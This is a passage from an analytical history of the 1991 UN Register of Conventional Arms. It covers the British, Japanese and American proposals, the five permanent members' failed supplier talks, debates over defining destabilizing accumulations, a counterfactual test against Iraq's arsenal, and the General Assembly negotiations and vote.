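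Britain's proposal was milder from the start. The British prime minister, John Major, proposed a UN register of arms sales on 8 April, at an informal meeting in Luxembourg of the leaders of the European Community's twelve member states. Three weeks later he told Parliament that the register was meant "to monitor the scale of arms build-up in any one country", according to Hansard (1991), the official record of its debates. The leaders had met to discuss the aftermath of the war, and Iraq's repression of the Kurds became their main topic, as the Irish prime minister reported in Dáil Éireann's *European Council Meeting* (1991). The meeting produced no formal conclusions. The decision that the Bulletin of the European Communities' *The Middle East* (1991) puts first is 150 million ecus (the Community's unit of account) in aid for refugees.

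Major's wording has the same mismatch as the later resolution: he wanted to monitor a stock of weapons by recording a flow.

For Britain it was an abrupt change of policy. Six months earlier the government had still been refusing to tell Parliament the annual value of its arms sales to Iraq. It also lacked the legal power to publish what a register would require. After the Assembly's vote in December, the foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, told the House of Commons that disclosure would "require additional powers" and promised a bill, as Hansard records. Embarrassment was one source of pressure. Laurance and colleagues trace much of the impetus for the register to the reporters' lists of firms that had supplied Iraq. With part of the trade already public, official disclosure looked less outlandish.

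Japan separately proposed the same idea in late May, when Prime Minister Toshiki Kaifu announced at a UN disarmament conference in Kyoto that Japan would ask the General Assembly to set up a UN system for reporting arms transfers. Japan had co-sponsored the 1976 draft, and one of its diplomats sat in the experts' group. It also exported no arms, so it did not risk offending customers. Japan and the Twelve later put forward the resolution together.

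Bush's own plan, announced on 29 May at the US Air Force Academy, aimed to control arms sales to the Middle East. He called on the five permanent members of the Security Council, who were also the leading arms exporters, to agree on guidelines for these sales. They would observe a "general code of responsible arms transfers" and avoid destabilising transfers. They would notify each other of certain sales in advance, meet if one of them thought another was breaking the guidelines, and produce an annual report on transfers. Laurance, looking back twenty years later in *1991 Arms Trade Control Efforts and Their Echoes*, calls the consultation among suppliers the most revolutionary part of the plan.

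Lewis, who was an American negotiator in the talks that followed, draws on that experience in *Multilateral Arms Transfer Restraint*. He writes that the plan was a response to the ease with which Iraq had bought a huge army, but also an attempt to forestall new restrictions from Congress. He also describes it as closely linked to Major's register, and the two leaders did not see their schemes as rivals.

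On 28 and 29 June, in the middle of the experts' last session, the leaders of the Twelve met again in Luxembourg, this time formally. They announced that they would present a resolution on the register to the next General Assembly and agreed on criteria to guide each country's arms exports, according to a Foreign Office minister's statement to Parliament that autumn, recorded in Hansard. Efforts to control the trade continued in Europe. The European Union adopted a code of conduct on arms exports in 1998 and made it legally binding in 2008, though each government still decides for itself whether a sale meets the criteria.

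At its London summit on 16 July, the Group of Seven (G7) large industrial democracies gave the fullest statement of what the Western powers wanted. In its *Declaration on Conventional Arms Transfers and NBC Non-proliferation* (1991), the leaders accepted that many states rely on imported arms for their security, but declared that Iraq had built an arsenal far beyond the needs of self-defence and that this must not happen again. They set out three principles: "transparency, consultation and action".

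Under transparency, the leaders backed the UN register and promised to work for its early adoption. All states would supply information regularly "after transfers have taken place". The leaders also urged more openness about total holdings, and a procedure by which one state could ask another to explain its figures. Under consultation, they welcomed the talks that the five permanent members had begun in Paris the week before. Under action, they said that all countries should refrain from destabilising sales and take special care with advanced weapons. But they named no weapon they would stop selling and no country they would stop supplying, and they left the sensitive items to be defined later. Only the register had an institution to run it and an assembly due to vote on it within months.

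### The talks among the five exporters

The Federation of American Scientists estimated that the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China made about 85 per cent of the world's arms sales. They were also the only sellers of the most complex and expensive weapons. If the five had agreed to limit their sales, another country would have found it very hard to arm itself as Iraq had.

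The five permanent members of the Security Council first met to discuss arms sales in Paris on 8 and 9 July 1991. They promised only to draw up guidelines and continue consulting, though The Christian Science Monitor ran the hopeful headline *Big Five to Cut Arms Sales* (1991). They also called for a freeze on ground-to-ground missiles in the Middle East and for inspections of nuclear activities there. According to Hansard, Major told Parliament on 12 July that they had endorsed the British proposal for a register.

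Their experts met in London in September, and on 17 and 18 October senior officials adopted the guidelines there. Each government promised to consider whether a sale met the buyer's legitimate needs for self-defence, and to avoid sales that would raise tension or bring destabilising weapons into a region. The Federation of American Scientists thought the guidelines were so open to interpretation that they were nearly meaningless. It had some evidence for this, since American officials had testified that none of their country's postwar sales to the Middle East, worth some $26 billion, would have broken them.

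The five also agreed to inform each other about transfers of seven types of weapon to the Middle East, but could not agree on when to do so. The General Assembly adopted almost the same seven types for the Register in December.

A country that orders fighter aircraft usually waits years for them. If the exporter tells its partners before it signs the contract, or soon afterwards, they have time to object. The American negotiators wanted notice so that a government that thought a sale dangerous could intervene through diplomatic channels before it was too late. If the exporter waits until delivery, the factory has built the aircraft and the buyer has probably paid for most of them, so the notice records the sale but comes too late to serve as a warning.

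Advance notice was a small concession for the United States, because its law already required the administration to notify Congress of any arms sale above $14 million and then wait 30 days. Lewis recalls that France and China both strongly opposed it. Accounts from the time blame only China, which wanted to notify the others only on delivery, but they relied on American officials, who may have preferred not to criticise France, an ally, in public. According to Lewis, a similar American proposal met resistance a few years later because most governments expected that Washington could press them into dropping a sale, while they could not do the same to Washington. The same fear probably contributed to the opposition in 1991 and 1992. The five also disagreed over whether the guidelines should apply worldwide, as Britain had suggested, or only to the Middle East.

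Two more meetings in 1992 did not break the deadlock. At the second, in Washington on 28 and 29 May, the five promised not to export equipment related to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, but they still could not agree to share information on conventional sales before shipment. By then, The Christian Science Monitor had published *Attempt to Cut Arms Sales Makes No Progress So Far*. A few days later, JTA published *U.S. Announces Big Saudi Arms Sale Days After Arms Control Conference*.

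American officials saw no contradiction in this. Richard Clarke, then an assistant secretary of state, had argued in 1991 that American weapons were not the problem in the Middle East, because no state that had an ongoing military relationship with Washington had been an aggressor. "It was not Kuwait that invaded Iraq," he said. The argument is fair but limited, because every exporter could say something similar about its own customers. Iraq had been a trusted customer of the Soviet Union and France until it invaded Kuwait in August 1990.

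The talks ended during the American election campaign. In September 1992 Bush announced the sale of 150 F-16s to Taiwan and 72 F-15s to Saudi Arabia, each at a rally at the manufacturer's plant. China regarded the Taiwan deal, worth almost $6 billion, as a breach of a 1982 agreement in which the United States had promised to reduce such sales gradually. It withdrew from the talks, and the five did not meet again on the subject.

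The Clinton administration merged what remained into negotiations on the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of exporting countries set up in 1996 to coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods. The United States again asked for advance notice and again failed to get it. The members agreed instead to report arms transfers to each other after they had taken place, as countries do under the UN Register.

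### Was reporting the safer choice?

Edward Laurance, an American political scientist who helped to draft the Register's procedures in 1992, argued that governments accepted it because importers and exporters both feared more drastic measures. In a 1993 article that Laurance and colleagues reprint in part, he wrote that importers had long suspected "a northern conspiracy to deprive them of their right to national security", and found a register "a safer response to the Iraq situation" than limits on what they could buy. Exporters, whose arms industries protested at the thought of export controls, took some comfort in the register as a first step. He expected the same fear to keep the Register going, since its failure might revive the more drastic proposals.

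No government said in 1991 that it wanted a register in order to protect its arms sales, and none was likely to. In public, the exporters presented reporting and restraint as parts of one programme, as the G7 leaders did. Their conduct is better evidence, and for the United States it mostly supports Laurance's view. The administration opposed the moratorium while it endorsed the register, first in Paris and then at the London summit. Gephardt had called for a halt to arms shipments, but less than a year later he was urging his colleagues to approve the sale of F-15s to Saudi Arabia. The manufacturer, based in his St Louis district, claimed that the sale would save as many as 40,000 jobs.

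Herbert Wulf, one of Laurance's co-authors, writes, however, that the American government co-sponsored the resolution only once it was clear that the Assembly would approve it. Washington had regarded earlier plans for a register as a rhetorical exercise with little bearing on real arms control. This suggests that the largest exporter tolerated the register more than it took comfort in it. Britain, also a large exporter, is an awkward case because it proposed a register before any government had formally proposed limits, and the proposal obliged it to change its own law.

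In his later article, Laurance made the stronger claim that the register became "the fallback position for a failed P5 effort", meaning the talks among the five. The dates do not support this. Major proposed the register seven weeks before Bush announced his plan and three months before the five first met, and the five endorsed the register at that meeting. It had been in operation for more than eight months when China walked out of the talks. Governments may still have backed the register early because they expected the talks to fail, but I know of none that said so in 1991.

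His suspicion that the Register helped make the talks fail is easier to believe. Lewis remembers that as work on the Register advanced, countries in the Wassenaar negotiations became unwilling to accept arms requirements that differed from those they had agreed to at the UN. Their modest UN commitment gave them a reason to refuse a stricter one.

There is less evidence about importers. The 1976 debate had shown that they were suspicious of supply controls, and outsiders expected that suspicion to return. Participants at a Ditchley Foundation conference on the arms trade thought that developing countries would deeply resent being denied dual-use technology, and that restrictions imposed by suppliers alone were unlikely to work for long. The experts from Egypt, Indonesia, Peru, Sri Lanka and Zimbabwe all approved the register in July, which suggests that importers could accept it.

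According to Chalmers and Greene (1994), in *The Development of the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms*, many importing states objected that the first proposal, for a "Register of International Arms Transfers", left out holdings and domestic production. In the autumn of 1991 they were objecting to the register itself, on the same grounds that had divided the Geneva conference of 1925.

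## What is an excessive and destabilizing accumulation, and how could reporting prevent one?

In resolution 46/36 L, the UN General Assembly declared its determination to prevent "the excessive and destabilizing accumulation of arms, including conventional arms". This is the closest thing the Register has to a stated purpose, but the resolution and its annex contain no definition of the phrase, no threshold for when a country has too many tanks, and no rule on who should decide.

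The surrounding text makes the phrase harder to apply. In the same sentence, the Assembly promised to take account of states' "legitimate security needs" and of "undiminished security at the lowest possible level of armaments", a UN formula meaning that arms cuts should leave no state less safe. In the next paragraph, it reaffirmed the right of self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter and inferred that states may acquire arms to defend themselves. Article 51 preserves a state's right to fight back, alone or with allies, when another attacks it, but does not mention buying weapons. The inference is reasonable, because a country without an arms industry has to get its weapons from abroad, but almost any buyer can rely on it. Iraq could have relied on it from 1982, when Iranian forces drove its army back and followed it across the border.

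The Assembly passed the question on to the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating body in Geneva, which decides by consensus. The Conference discussed it in 1993 and 1994 without agreeing on a definition.

The United Nations has used both "and" and "or" in this phrase. The UN experts who proposed the register in July 1991 warned governments against "excessive or destabilising" build-ups, but a few paragraphs later they hoped the register would reveal a build-up "manifestly excessive and destabilizing". UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, now uses "or" on its web page *Military confidence building measures*. The wording matters because "and" covers only arsenals that are both too large and dangerous, while "or" requires just one of the two.

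### Too many weapons, or the wrong ones

Whether an arsenal is excessive depends on what its owner needs. Suppose a government with no hostile neighbour buys 300 tanks to please its generals, but has crews for only 60 and stores the rest. It has wasted money that a poor country could have spent on schools, which was one of the Assembly's complaints about the arms trade, but its neighbours have little reason to react.

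Whether an arsenal is destabilizing depends on how other states respond to it, and even a small purchase can be enough. In January 1997 Cyprus ordered a few batteries of Russian S-300 anti-aircraft missiles. Turkey, which had a far stronger air force, threatened to use force to stop the deployment. After almost two years of crisis, Cyprus agreed to send the missiles to the Greek island of Crete instead. A few air-defence batteries are hard to call excessive for a country with almost no air force. The purchase would also not have appeared in the Register, because the government experts who wrote its working rules in 1992 had left out ground-to-air missiles as defensive weapons.

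Laurance and colleagues report that those experts tried to focus on offensive weapons but could not agree on what "offensive" meant. The Dutch diplomat Onno Kervers, who sat on a later review group, said that the seven categories had been chosen with surprise attack in mind. But in *Enhancing the Value of the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms* (1998), he also doubted that any weapon is purely defensive. A missile that protects a city, for example, can also protect an advancing army.

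In 1991, the United Nations experts described how a state may buy only what it thinks it needs, yet its neighbours may still feel threatened and buy more themselves. Political scientists call this problem the security dilemma. Because of it, two honest governments can both have good reasons to disagree about whether a purchase is destabilizing.

Europe had avoided the problem by negotiating numerical limits. Under the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, the two alliances accepted ceilings on five types of weapon, partly to remove the ability to launch a surprise attack. A tank above the ceiling counted as excessive because the parties had agreed on the limit. Hendrik Wagenmakers, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the 1992 panel of experts, thought other regions might one day formally agree on what was clearly excessive or destabilizing. The Middle East had no such agreement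 in 1991 and still has none.

### The Wassenaar questions

The Wassenaar Arrangement, the exporters' group founded in 1996, made the most detailed attempt at criteria for destabilizing accumulations. By its own account, preventing them was one of its main aims. WTO's *Wassenaar Arrangement on Export Controls for Conventional Arms and Dual-Use Goods*, a short guide for traders, describes them almost circularly as dangerous build-ups that could harm regional and international security and stability.

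On 3 December 1998 the members approved a much longer paper, the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Elements for Objective Analysis and Advice Concerning Potentially Destabilising Accumulations* (1998), which they amended in 2004 and 2011. The word "excessive" has gone from the title, although the idea survives in the text. The paper consists mostly of questions for officials to consider when they decide on an arms export. They fall under six headings:

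- the buyer's motives, including its military doctrine, any territorial claims and whether it wants the weapons for prestige or to copy them;
- the regional balance, including the size, training and morale of the armed forces, the weapons they have in service and in store, and how neighbours would see the purchase;
- the buyer's political and economic standing, including its record on arms control treaties, whether it reports to the UN Register and whether it can afford its armed forces;
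- operational capability, such as whether the weapons would be new to the region or hard to counter, and whether the buyer has enough trained people to use them;
- military technology, above all whether the deal would help the buyer to produce weapons itself;
- other factors, such as the risk that the weapons will reach terrorists or the illicit trade.

One of the questions is whether potential adversaries would feel they had to risk using force first in a crisis. This is probably the clearest meaning anyone has given to "destabilizing", that the weapons make it more dangerous to wait. Another question is whether an accumulation would protect a state's offensive forces so well that others would see it as destabilizing, which is close to Turkey's complaint about Cyprus. The members also recognised that a weapon that is harmless alone may be dangerous in combination with others.

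The paper covers weapons that a state makes as well as those it buys, and existing stocks as well as new deliveries. To answer the paper's questions, a government would need far more information than states report to the Register.

But the answers do not determine whether an accumulation is excessive and destabilizing. According to the explanatory note in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Compendium of Best Practice Documents* (2018), the paper is not binding, its elements have no fixed order of priority, and its list is incomplete. Each government still makes its own licensing decisions.

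The American sale of F-16s to Taiwan in 1992 is a case where these questions lead to conflicting answers. Washington could say the purchase was a proportionate response to a threat, because China was buying modern fighters from Russia, while Beijing could say it would raise tension or lead others to buy more. The paper gives officials no basis for deciding which answer should prevail.

Iraq is an easier case, at least in hindsight. By 1989 it had attacked Iran, had once claimed Kuwait as its own territory, and could not pay its debts. But in 1984 it was fighting Iran, which had about three times its population, and an exporter could have gone through the questions in good faith and approved the sale. The questions are most useful for making officials justify a decision, and they would not have forced the Soviet Union, France and China to reach the same one.

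### How publicity was supposed to work

The United Nations experts expected governments to restrain themselves once they had better information. Because the experts were not proposing to forbid anything, they did not need a precise definition of an excessive and destabilizing accumulation. Their argument depends on three effects of reporting, which work in different ways, and any one of them can fail without the others failing.

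First, reporting corrects exaggerated fears. A government that does not know what its rival is buying tends to plan for the worst. Suppose it believes the rival imported between 100 and 400 tanks last year, and prepares for 400. If an official return shows 150, it can safely prepare for 250 fewer. The rival then has less to fear, and both can save money. The experts thought offering the information voluntarily would also build trust, because it would show that a government was ready to talk.

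But the return might show 400 tanks. The experts conceded that governments were unlikely to hold back if they learned only that a potentially hostile country was becoming much stronger. They also accepted that some states might buy more arms than they would have without the information. In the example, this would happen if the government had assumed that its rival was importing only 100 tanks. Accurate figures therefore reduce arming only where governments overestimate the threat, and can increase it where they underestimate the threat.

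The experts replied that reports revealing a dangerous imbalance could still be useful if they led governments to correct it before it caused a war. This is fair, but it changes the argument, because governments may correct the imbalance by supplying more weapons to the weaker side.

Publicity was also supposed to restrain buyers and sellers directly. A minister who knows that a sale will become public may think harder about it, and voters and legislators can object. The experts suggested that the expectation of publicity could change a deal even if the figures appeared long afterwards. This matters for the Register because it records weapons only after delivery.

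A government that turns down an arms sale often suspects that another exporter will take it. Supporters of reporting also argued that if every exporter reported, that government could check whether the others were holding back too. But it might find that they were not, and the same figures could then support the excuse that somebody else will sell the weapons anyway.

Finally, yearly figures were supposed to reveal trends early enough for governments to act. The experts seem to have expected the register to expose only blatant build-ups, since they used the word "manifestly."

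They also accepted limits on what governments should disclose. Precise locations and performance figures might help an attacker, so they thought transparency could not reasonably require disclosing them. They noted that building confidence between rivals would take more detailed measures than informing the public would, and that a government can report its arms trade only if it knows about and controls that trade.

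The experts pointed to recent successes as evidence. In the Stockholm Document of 1986, European states, the United States and Canada agreed to be more open about some military activities, which helped prepare the way for the 1990 treaty on conventional forces. The United States and the Soviet Union had made progress on nuclear testing after becoming more open with each other, and visits to chemical weapons sites had helped the talks on a ban.

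These examples are encouraging but a poor test of the theory, because they all date from a period when US-Soviet relations were improving for other reasons and the governments involved were already negotiating. Most likely, openness both helped relations improve and became possible because they were improving. The experts did not try to separate the two effects.

Kervers recalls that when the 1997 review group discussed adding more data to the Register, experts from several countries questioned whether openness makes states more secure at all. Chalmers and Greene, in a text that Laurance and colleagues reprint in part, explain that such doubts need not be paranoid, because weak states often rely on uncertainty to look stronger. If the Soviet Union had disclosed its nuclear forces in the 1950s, they suggest, the United States might have become more confident that it could destroy them in a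 first strike. They also warn that officials may give too much weight to what is easy to count and neglect training or the quality of weapons.

### Iraq under an imaginary register

If the Register had existed from January 1980 with the rules of 1991, Iraq might well have reported nothing. Libya, Egypt and Israel were the only Middle Eastern countries that reported in the Register's actual first year. But Laurance and colleagues found that the exporters who reported accounted for 98 per cent of the value of major arms exports, and that Saudi Arabia's imports could be reconstructed from its suppliers' returns. If the Soviet Union, its allies, France and China had reported as fully in the 1980s, outsiders could have done the same for Iraq.

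The returns would have shown most of the tanks and combat aircraft in SIPRI's database, with the year and supplier of each batch. They might also have filled some gaps. For 1992, governments reported 1,676 pieces of large-calibre artillery, almost three times as many as SIPRI had found, and some of the transfers had not been publicly known, including Chinese artillery for Iran.

Reports to the Register would have revealed much less about Western sales. The Land Rovers and radar that Britain sold fall outside its seven categories. The American helicopters would have counted only if they carried guided weapons and a system for aiming them. Machine tools, the laboratories at Sa'ad 16 and the work that extended the range of the Scuds would not have appeared.

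The returns for 1989, the last full year before the invasion of Kuwait, would have been due on 30 April 1990. Diplomats could have consulted them from then on, since member states' representatives have access to the Register at any time. The UN published the first returns in the autumn of 1993, and on that timetable the public would not have seen the 1989 figures until after the invasion. The UN has since become faster, and its 2025 report is dated 22 July (United Nations, 2025). Even on that schedule, the public would have seen the figures only eleven days before Iraqi troops crossed the border. Weapons delivered in the first seven months of 1990 would not have appeared in the Register until spring 1991, after the war had ended.

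The delay would have mattered less if the earlier returns had contained a clear warning. But by SIPRI's measure, Iraq's arms imports in 1989 were less than a third of their 1984 peak. An analyst looking for a dangerous trend would have seen imports fall every year since 1987, and would probably have concluded that Iraq was scaling back its military after a long war.

There is little evidence that more accurate figures would have calmed anyone. Iran armed itself because Iraq had invaded it, not because it had overestimated Iraq's imports. Kuwait and Saudi Arabia had helped pay for Iraq's war, and if they misjudged Iraq, they feared it too little. Accurate reporting might have led them to buy more weapons, a possibility the United Nations experts had conceded. That might have been prudent for Saudi Arabia, but Kuwait was too small to match Iraq's army whatever it bought. Official figures could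 have corrected Campaign Against Arms Trade's large overestimate of Iraq's British radars, but the Register does not cover radars.

Iraq's case also weakens the claim that publicity restrains sellers. Its main suppliers were public knowledge by 1984, yet deliveries peaked that year and remained high for three more. The Soviet and Chinese governments did not face free elections or newspapers that would campaign against arms sales. Publicity might have had more effect in Britain and the United States, where legislators and reporters could challenge sales, but those countries would have had little or nothing to report. France was a democracy and a large supplier, and its sales to Iraq were already well known.

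Publicity also prevents a buildup only if those who learn of it disapprove. During most of the 1980s, many governments were more worried about an Iranian victory than an Iraqi one. In *The Future of the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms*, a critical review for SIPRI of the Register's first ten years, Wezeman (2003) points out that Iraq had acquired much of its arsenal through deals that were legal at the time. A register would have found no smuggling to expose in those deals, and the exporters already knew what they were selling and thought they had good reasons.

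### What came as a surprise in August 1990

Governments were surprised in August 1990 mainly by Iraq's intentions. In mid-July Saddam Hussein publicly threatened Gulf states that he accused of pumping too much oil and driving down the price. By the end of the month, American satellites had observed about 100,000 Iraqi troops, with tanks, near the Kuwaiti border. Many officials thought Saddam was bluffing to extract money from Kuwait, and Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, passed on assurances that Saddam would not attack. In the last days of July, some American intelligence analysts did predict an invasion, but they based their prediction on the movement of troops and supplies rather than on Iraq's past arms purchases.

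Figures on arms imports are limited evidence of a country's intentions. A country that buys bridging equipment and tank transporters may be planning to cross a border, but the Register covers neither. Even if Iraq's purchases of such equipment had been reported, the eight-year land war it had just fought would have explained them.

The real surprise about Iraq's capabilities was the secret uranium programme that inspectors found in 1991, and a register of conventional arms could not have revealed it.

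Even Kervers, who defended the Register as a modest but useful measure, drew too broad a lesson from Iraq. He argued that Iraq's destabilizing build-up had come almost entirely from unbridled exports, so it was understandable that the Register concentrated on transfers. His claim about exports is roughly true of Iraq's tanks and aircraft, but it does not follow that counting those exports would have stopped them.

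### The case for official figures

The Register's defenders can object that this test is unfair, because the experts never claimed that reporting would stop a determined aggressor. They were mainly concerned with wary neighbours who arm because they misjudge each other, and a theory about misjudgement may work well elsewhere even if it would have failed in Iraq. Defenders can also say that a register in its tenth year would have changed the governments reporting to it. Chalmers and Greene point out that a government has to collect information before it can disclose it, which strengthens its control over the agencies involved. After a decade of yearly returns, the British government would have found it harder to keep its arms sales to Iraq from Parliament.

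Their best argument is that official figures are useful in ways that better unofficial ones are not. A government can dismiss SIPRI's estimate as a research institute's guess, but it can hardly dismiss the figures it reported itself. Adam Daniel Rotfeld, SIPRI's director, made this point against his own institute's interest in the foreword to the book by Laurance and colleagues. He wrote that without agreed official data, a government that wants to stall can keep questioning the numbers. Wagenmakers added that UN rules keep non-governmental information out of official debates. He probably overstated the rule, since delegates do quote outside research in their speeches, but official figures are certainly easier to raise. Wezeman agrees that they are harder to deny, though he adds that many governments now publish the same information elsewhere.

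Laurance argued that a state reporting a sale was in effect publicly declaring that it did not consider the sale destabilizing. Another government could then ask it to explain why. Had the Register existed in 1985, for example, Israel or Iran could have cited France's return and asked French diplomats why Iraq needed the aircraft.

They would probably have received a polite answer but no change of policy. In 1984 the United Nations officially found that Iran had suffered a chemical attack, which was far worse than importing tanks. Governments discussed the finding openly at the UN, but Iraq's arms suppliers went on delivering. The finding did have some effect. In 1985 a group of mostly Western governments began to coordinate their controls on the ingredients of chemical weapons, as the Australia Group. These governments were willing to act on a narrow problem that nearly all of them condemned,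 but there was no similar agreement about selling tanks to Iraq.

Ten years of experience gave the Register's defenders little further evidence. Wezeman concluded in 2003 that it was difficult to identify build-ups from the Register's data, let alone prevent them. Governments still claim more for it. At the General Assembly's 80th session, which opened in September 2025, a delegate told the First Committee that the Register was a key mechanism for identifying destabilizing accumulations around the world, according to a United Nations transcript. The delegate was sceptical about expanding it.

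Official figures on Iraq's arsenal would have been most useful after the ceasefire of August 1988. During the war with Iran, Iraq could say that it needed every tank it had. When the fighting stopped, its needs fell sharply but its arsenal did not, so an arguably legitimate accumulation became excessive even without new deliveries. A neighbour might reasonably have asked Baghdad why it was keeping some 5,000 tanks in peacetime, but the returns from Iraq's suppliers would have shown only how few new ones it was buying.

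## Why does the Register ask for transfers but only invite data on stocks and production?

Two hypothetical rival neighbours, Northland and Southland, start with 200 tanks each. Northland builds 40 a year in its own factory, while Southland has no factory and imports 40 a year. After ten years, if neither has lost or scrapped any, both have 600 tanks. But Southland's Register entries total 400 imported tanks, while Northland has filed ten nil returns. Someone who read only the Register would conclude that Southland was arming heavily and that its neighbour was doing nothing.

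A register of transfers exposes importers even if they don't report, but it reveals very little about countries that make their own weapons. If Southland refused to report its 400 imported tanks, its supplier would still list them as exports. Northland, which builds its own tanks, could report on time and truthfully every year without disclosing any of them.

Arms exporters have more to report, but their returns list weapons that go to other countries' armies. According to the UN General Assembly's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the 66th Meeting* (1991), Cuba's delegate, Mujica Cantelar, said shortly before the Assembly voted on the Register on 9 December 1991 that the main producers, particularly the United States, exported only 5 to 15 per cent of what they made. If a country with that export share builds 1,000 tanks, the Register will show the 50 to 150 it sells but not the 850 to 950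 that go to its own army.

Mujica Cantelar gave no source for the figure. It is plausible for the United States, whose own forces bought far more than foreign customers did, but probably too low for France, where arms makers depended heavily on exports. The objection does not depend on a precise figure, because a country's neighbours have to worry about the weapons it keeps, whatever it sells abroad.

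Delegates had made the same complaint at Geneva in 1925 and in the First Committee in 1976, and it was sound. Herbert Wulf, who led SIPRI's research on arms transfers, conceded in the book by Laurance and colleagues that a register of transfers would, over the years, give a fairly detailed picture of what importing countries possessed, while the major producers could go on concealing their own arsenals.

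The obvious remedy is to report holdings. If Northland and Southland both did so, each would show an increase of 40 tanks a year, wherever the tanks came from. Outsiders could also estimate the output of Northland's factory. If Northland's holdings rose by 35 in a year when it traded no tanks and scrapped five, the factory must have delivered 40. Figures on holdings would have met most of the objection even without separate figures on production, but in 1991 the Register's sponsors offered only to invite states to submit them.

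### Three days in November

At the start of the autumn, the European Community and Japan had a draft for a register of transfers alone. They could explain leaving out stocks and production because the Assembly had asked United Nations experts in 1988 to study only international transfers. But developing countries strongly opposed the draft, and Laurance and colleagues name Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and Pakistan among the opponents. Besides having purchases to worry about, Brazil and Egypt had both sold arms to Iraq, and figures on production would also have revealed what their own factories made.

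On 13 November the sponsors submitted a revised draft. The UN General Assembly lists 28 sponsors, including Japan, the Soviet Union and all twelve members of the European Community. Bolivia and Venezuela were the only developing countries outside Europe. No African or Arab government was a sponsor, although the resolution was a response to a war in the Middle East.

The United States was also missing from this list, which fits Wulf's account that Washington became a sponsor only once it was clear that the Assembly would approve the Register. The Americans joined some time after 13 November, when almost two months of the session had passed. Wulf explains that they had been reluctant because they disliked some of the limits that others proposed and thought that the limits they did want, on Soviet exports, were impossible to negotiate. A register of transfers alone would have been a small burden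 for them, since most American production went to American forces and the administration already had to notify Congress of large foreign sales. The late signature therefore looks more like indifference, followed by a wish not to be left out, than a defence of military secrets.

On 14 November Egypt submitted amendments that would have rewritten the central paragraphs of the draft. In the text that the UN General Assembly circulated, Egypt asked for a "comprehensive, universal, non-discriminatory and voluntary" register that would cover production, stockpiles, transfers, delivery systems and the transfer of arms technology on the same footing. A panel of experts would first have written the procedures, taking account of each region's circumstances, and governments would have started reporting on terms that the Assembly was to approve in the autumn of 1992. By the autumn of 1993, the same panel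 would have recommended how to include weapons of mass destruction and new weapons still under development.

Egypt's plan would have widened the Register and treated producers and importers alike, but it would also have weakened the reporting request for both. It would only have invited governments to report on transfers, as on everything else.

The amendments would also have deleted paragraphs 12 to 15. In the final resolution, these paragraphs give the hardest subjects to the Conference on Disarmament, and they probably did the same in the draft. Any member can block a decision at the Conference. Egypt's amendments would have kept these subjects with a panel that reported to the Assembly, where developing countries had the majority, making it harder for a few governments to stop work on them.

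The next day, just before the First Committee voted, the Dutch delegation read out further changes to the draft. According to Laurance and colleagues, these were meant to satisfy some of the countries that wanted a wider register. The most important concession in the final text is the invitation to supply information on holdings and national production.

The UN General Assembly's *Reports of the First Committee on Agenda Items 47 to 68* (1991) records that the committee took no action on Egypt's amendments. Egypt most likely accepted the oral changes as a partial substitute and dropped its own text, since it voted for the resolution in December. Cuba asked for a recorded vote and voted against the draft. North Korea and Singapore abstained. Singapore's delegation had not had time to study the changes or consult its government. Syria had not had time to study them either, but voted in favour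 because it hoped they would meet some of its concerns.

At the same meeting, the committee adopted a separate draft on international arms transfers without a vote. It dealt mainly with the illicit trade and asked governments to tighten their laws and keep weapons away from terrorists, drug traffickers and mercenaries. Buyers and sellers could easily agree on this because it did not require any government to reveal how well armed it was.

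On 6 December the committee's rapporteur, Pablo Emilio Sader of Uruguay, told the Assembly that no other subject that session had been negotiated so intensely, according to the UN General Assembly's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the 65th Meeting* (1991). He also reported that the committee had adopted about 60 per cent of its drafts without a vote, compared with half in the previous year. The Register's sponsors had wanted their draft to be adopted without a vote too. Sader's summary described a register of transfers, stocks and acquisitions as though governments would report all three on equal terms, but the text did not provide for that.

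The Assembly had planned to vote that day, but its budget committee had not finished examining what the resolution would cost, so the vote moved to Monday, 9 December. The UN's disarmament department needed a modern database to run the Register.

### The vote of 9 December

Before the vote, Mujica Cantelar of Cuba said that his government did not oppose a register in principle and that one might be useful. It opposed a "partial and selective" register that covered transfers of conventional weapons but not their production and stockpiling, nor advanced military technology, research and development, or weapons of mass destruction. He argued that weapons must be produced before they can be transferred, so any serious register had to begin with production. He blamed the result on the intransigence of some of the sponsors.

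Cuba also had two complaints about procedure. It thought a group of experts should have examined the annex of weapons categories and reporting rules before the sponsors attached it. It also found the commitment to widen the Register later "too ambiguous" and wanted the Assembly to state exactly which subjects it would add.

Cuba's representative then announced that Cuba would abstain rather than vote against. Several sponsors had asked his government, separately and together, to change its vote. Cuba chose to read these requests as a sign that the sponsors wanted to meet its concerns, and hoped for more flexibility the following year. It won no changes to the text, and he said its reservations remained.

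The sponsors gained more from the switch than Cuba did. A Cuban no on 9 December would have been the only vote against the resolution. It would not have changed the outcome, but a vote of 150 to none let supporters say that nobody had opposed the Register. Cuba avoided standing alone against a text sponsored by the Soviet Union, its main ally and arms supplier for thirty years.

Iraq also abstained and did not explain why. A register of transfers would have recorded little about Iraq then, because the Security Council had banned arms sales to it.

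The UN General Assembly lists 14 members that did not vote, including China and Syria. At least ten of the 14, including those two, were present to vote in the next ballot that morning, on UN disarmament centres. China had also voted on several resolutions earlier in the meeting, so its decision not to vote on this one looks deliberate, but it gave no explanation in the meeting. It later reported its transfers to the Register for the first year. Some of the other members may have been out of the hall, and El Salvador and Sudan later told UN staff that they had meant to vote in favour.

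Syria explained that it had withdrawn the support it gave in November because its delegation, once it had time to read the changes the Netherlands had announced, found them inadequate. North Korea and Singapore switched to voting in favour. Singapore said it had now consulted its government, though it thought the resolution would have won stronger support if it had taken more account of national security interests.

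### Reservations and rivalries

Pakistan made the fullest case for a wider register of any country that spoke after the vote. Its delegate said that the General Assembly should have endorsed one that covered production, stockpiles, transfers, delivery systems and arms technology simultaneously and "at par", which is almost the same list as in Egypt's amendments. Pakistan also argued that governments build up weapons because of territorial disputes, foreign occupation, regional ambitions and the denial of self-determination, and that publicity would achieve little while these lasted.

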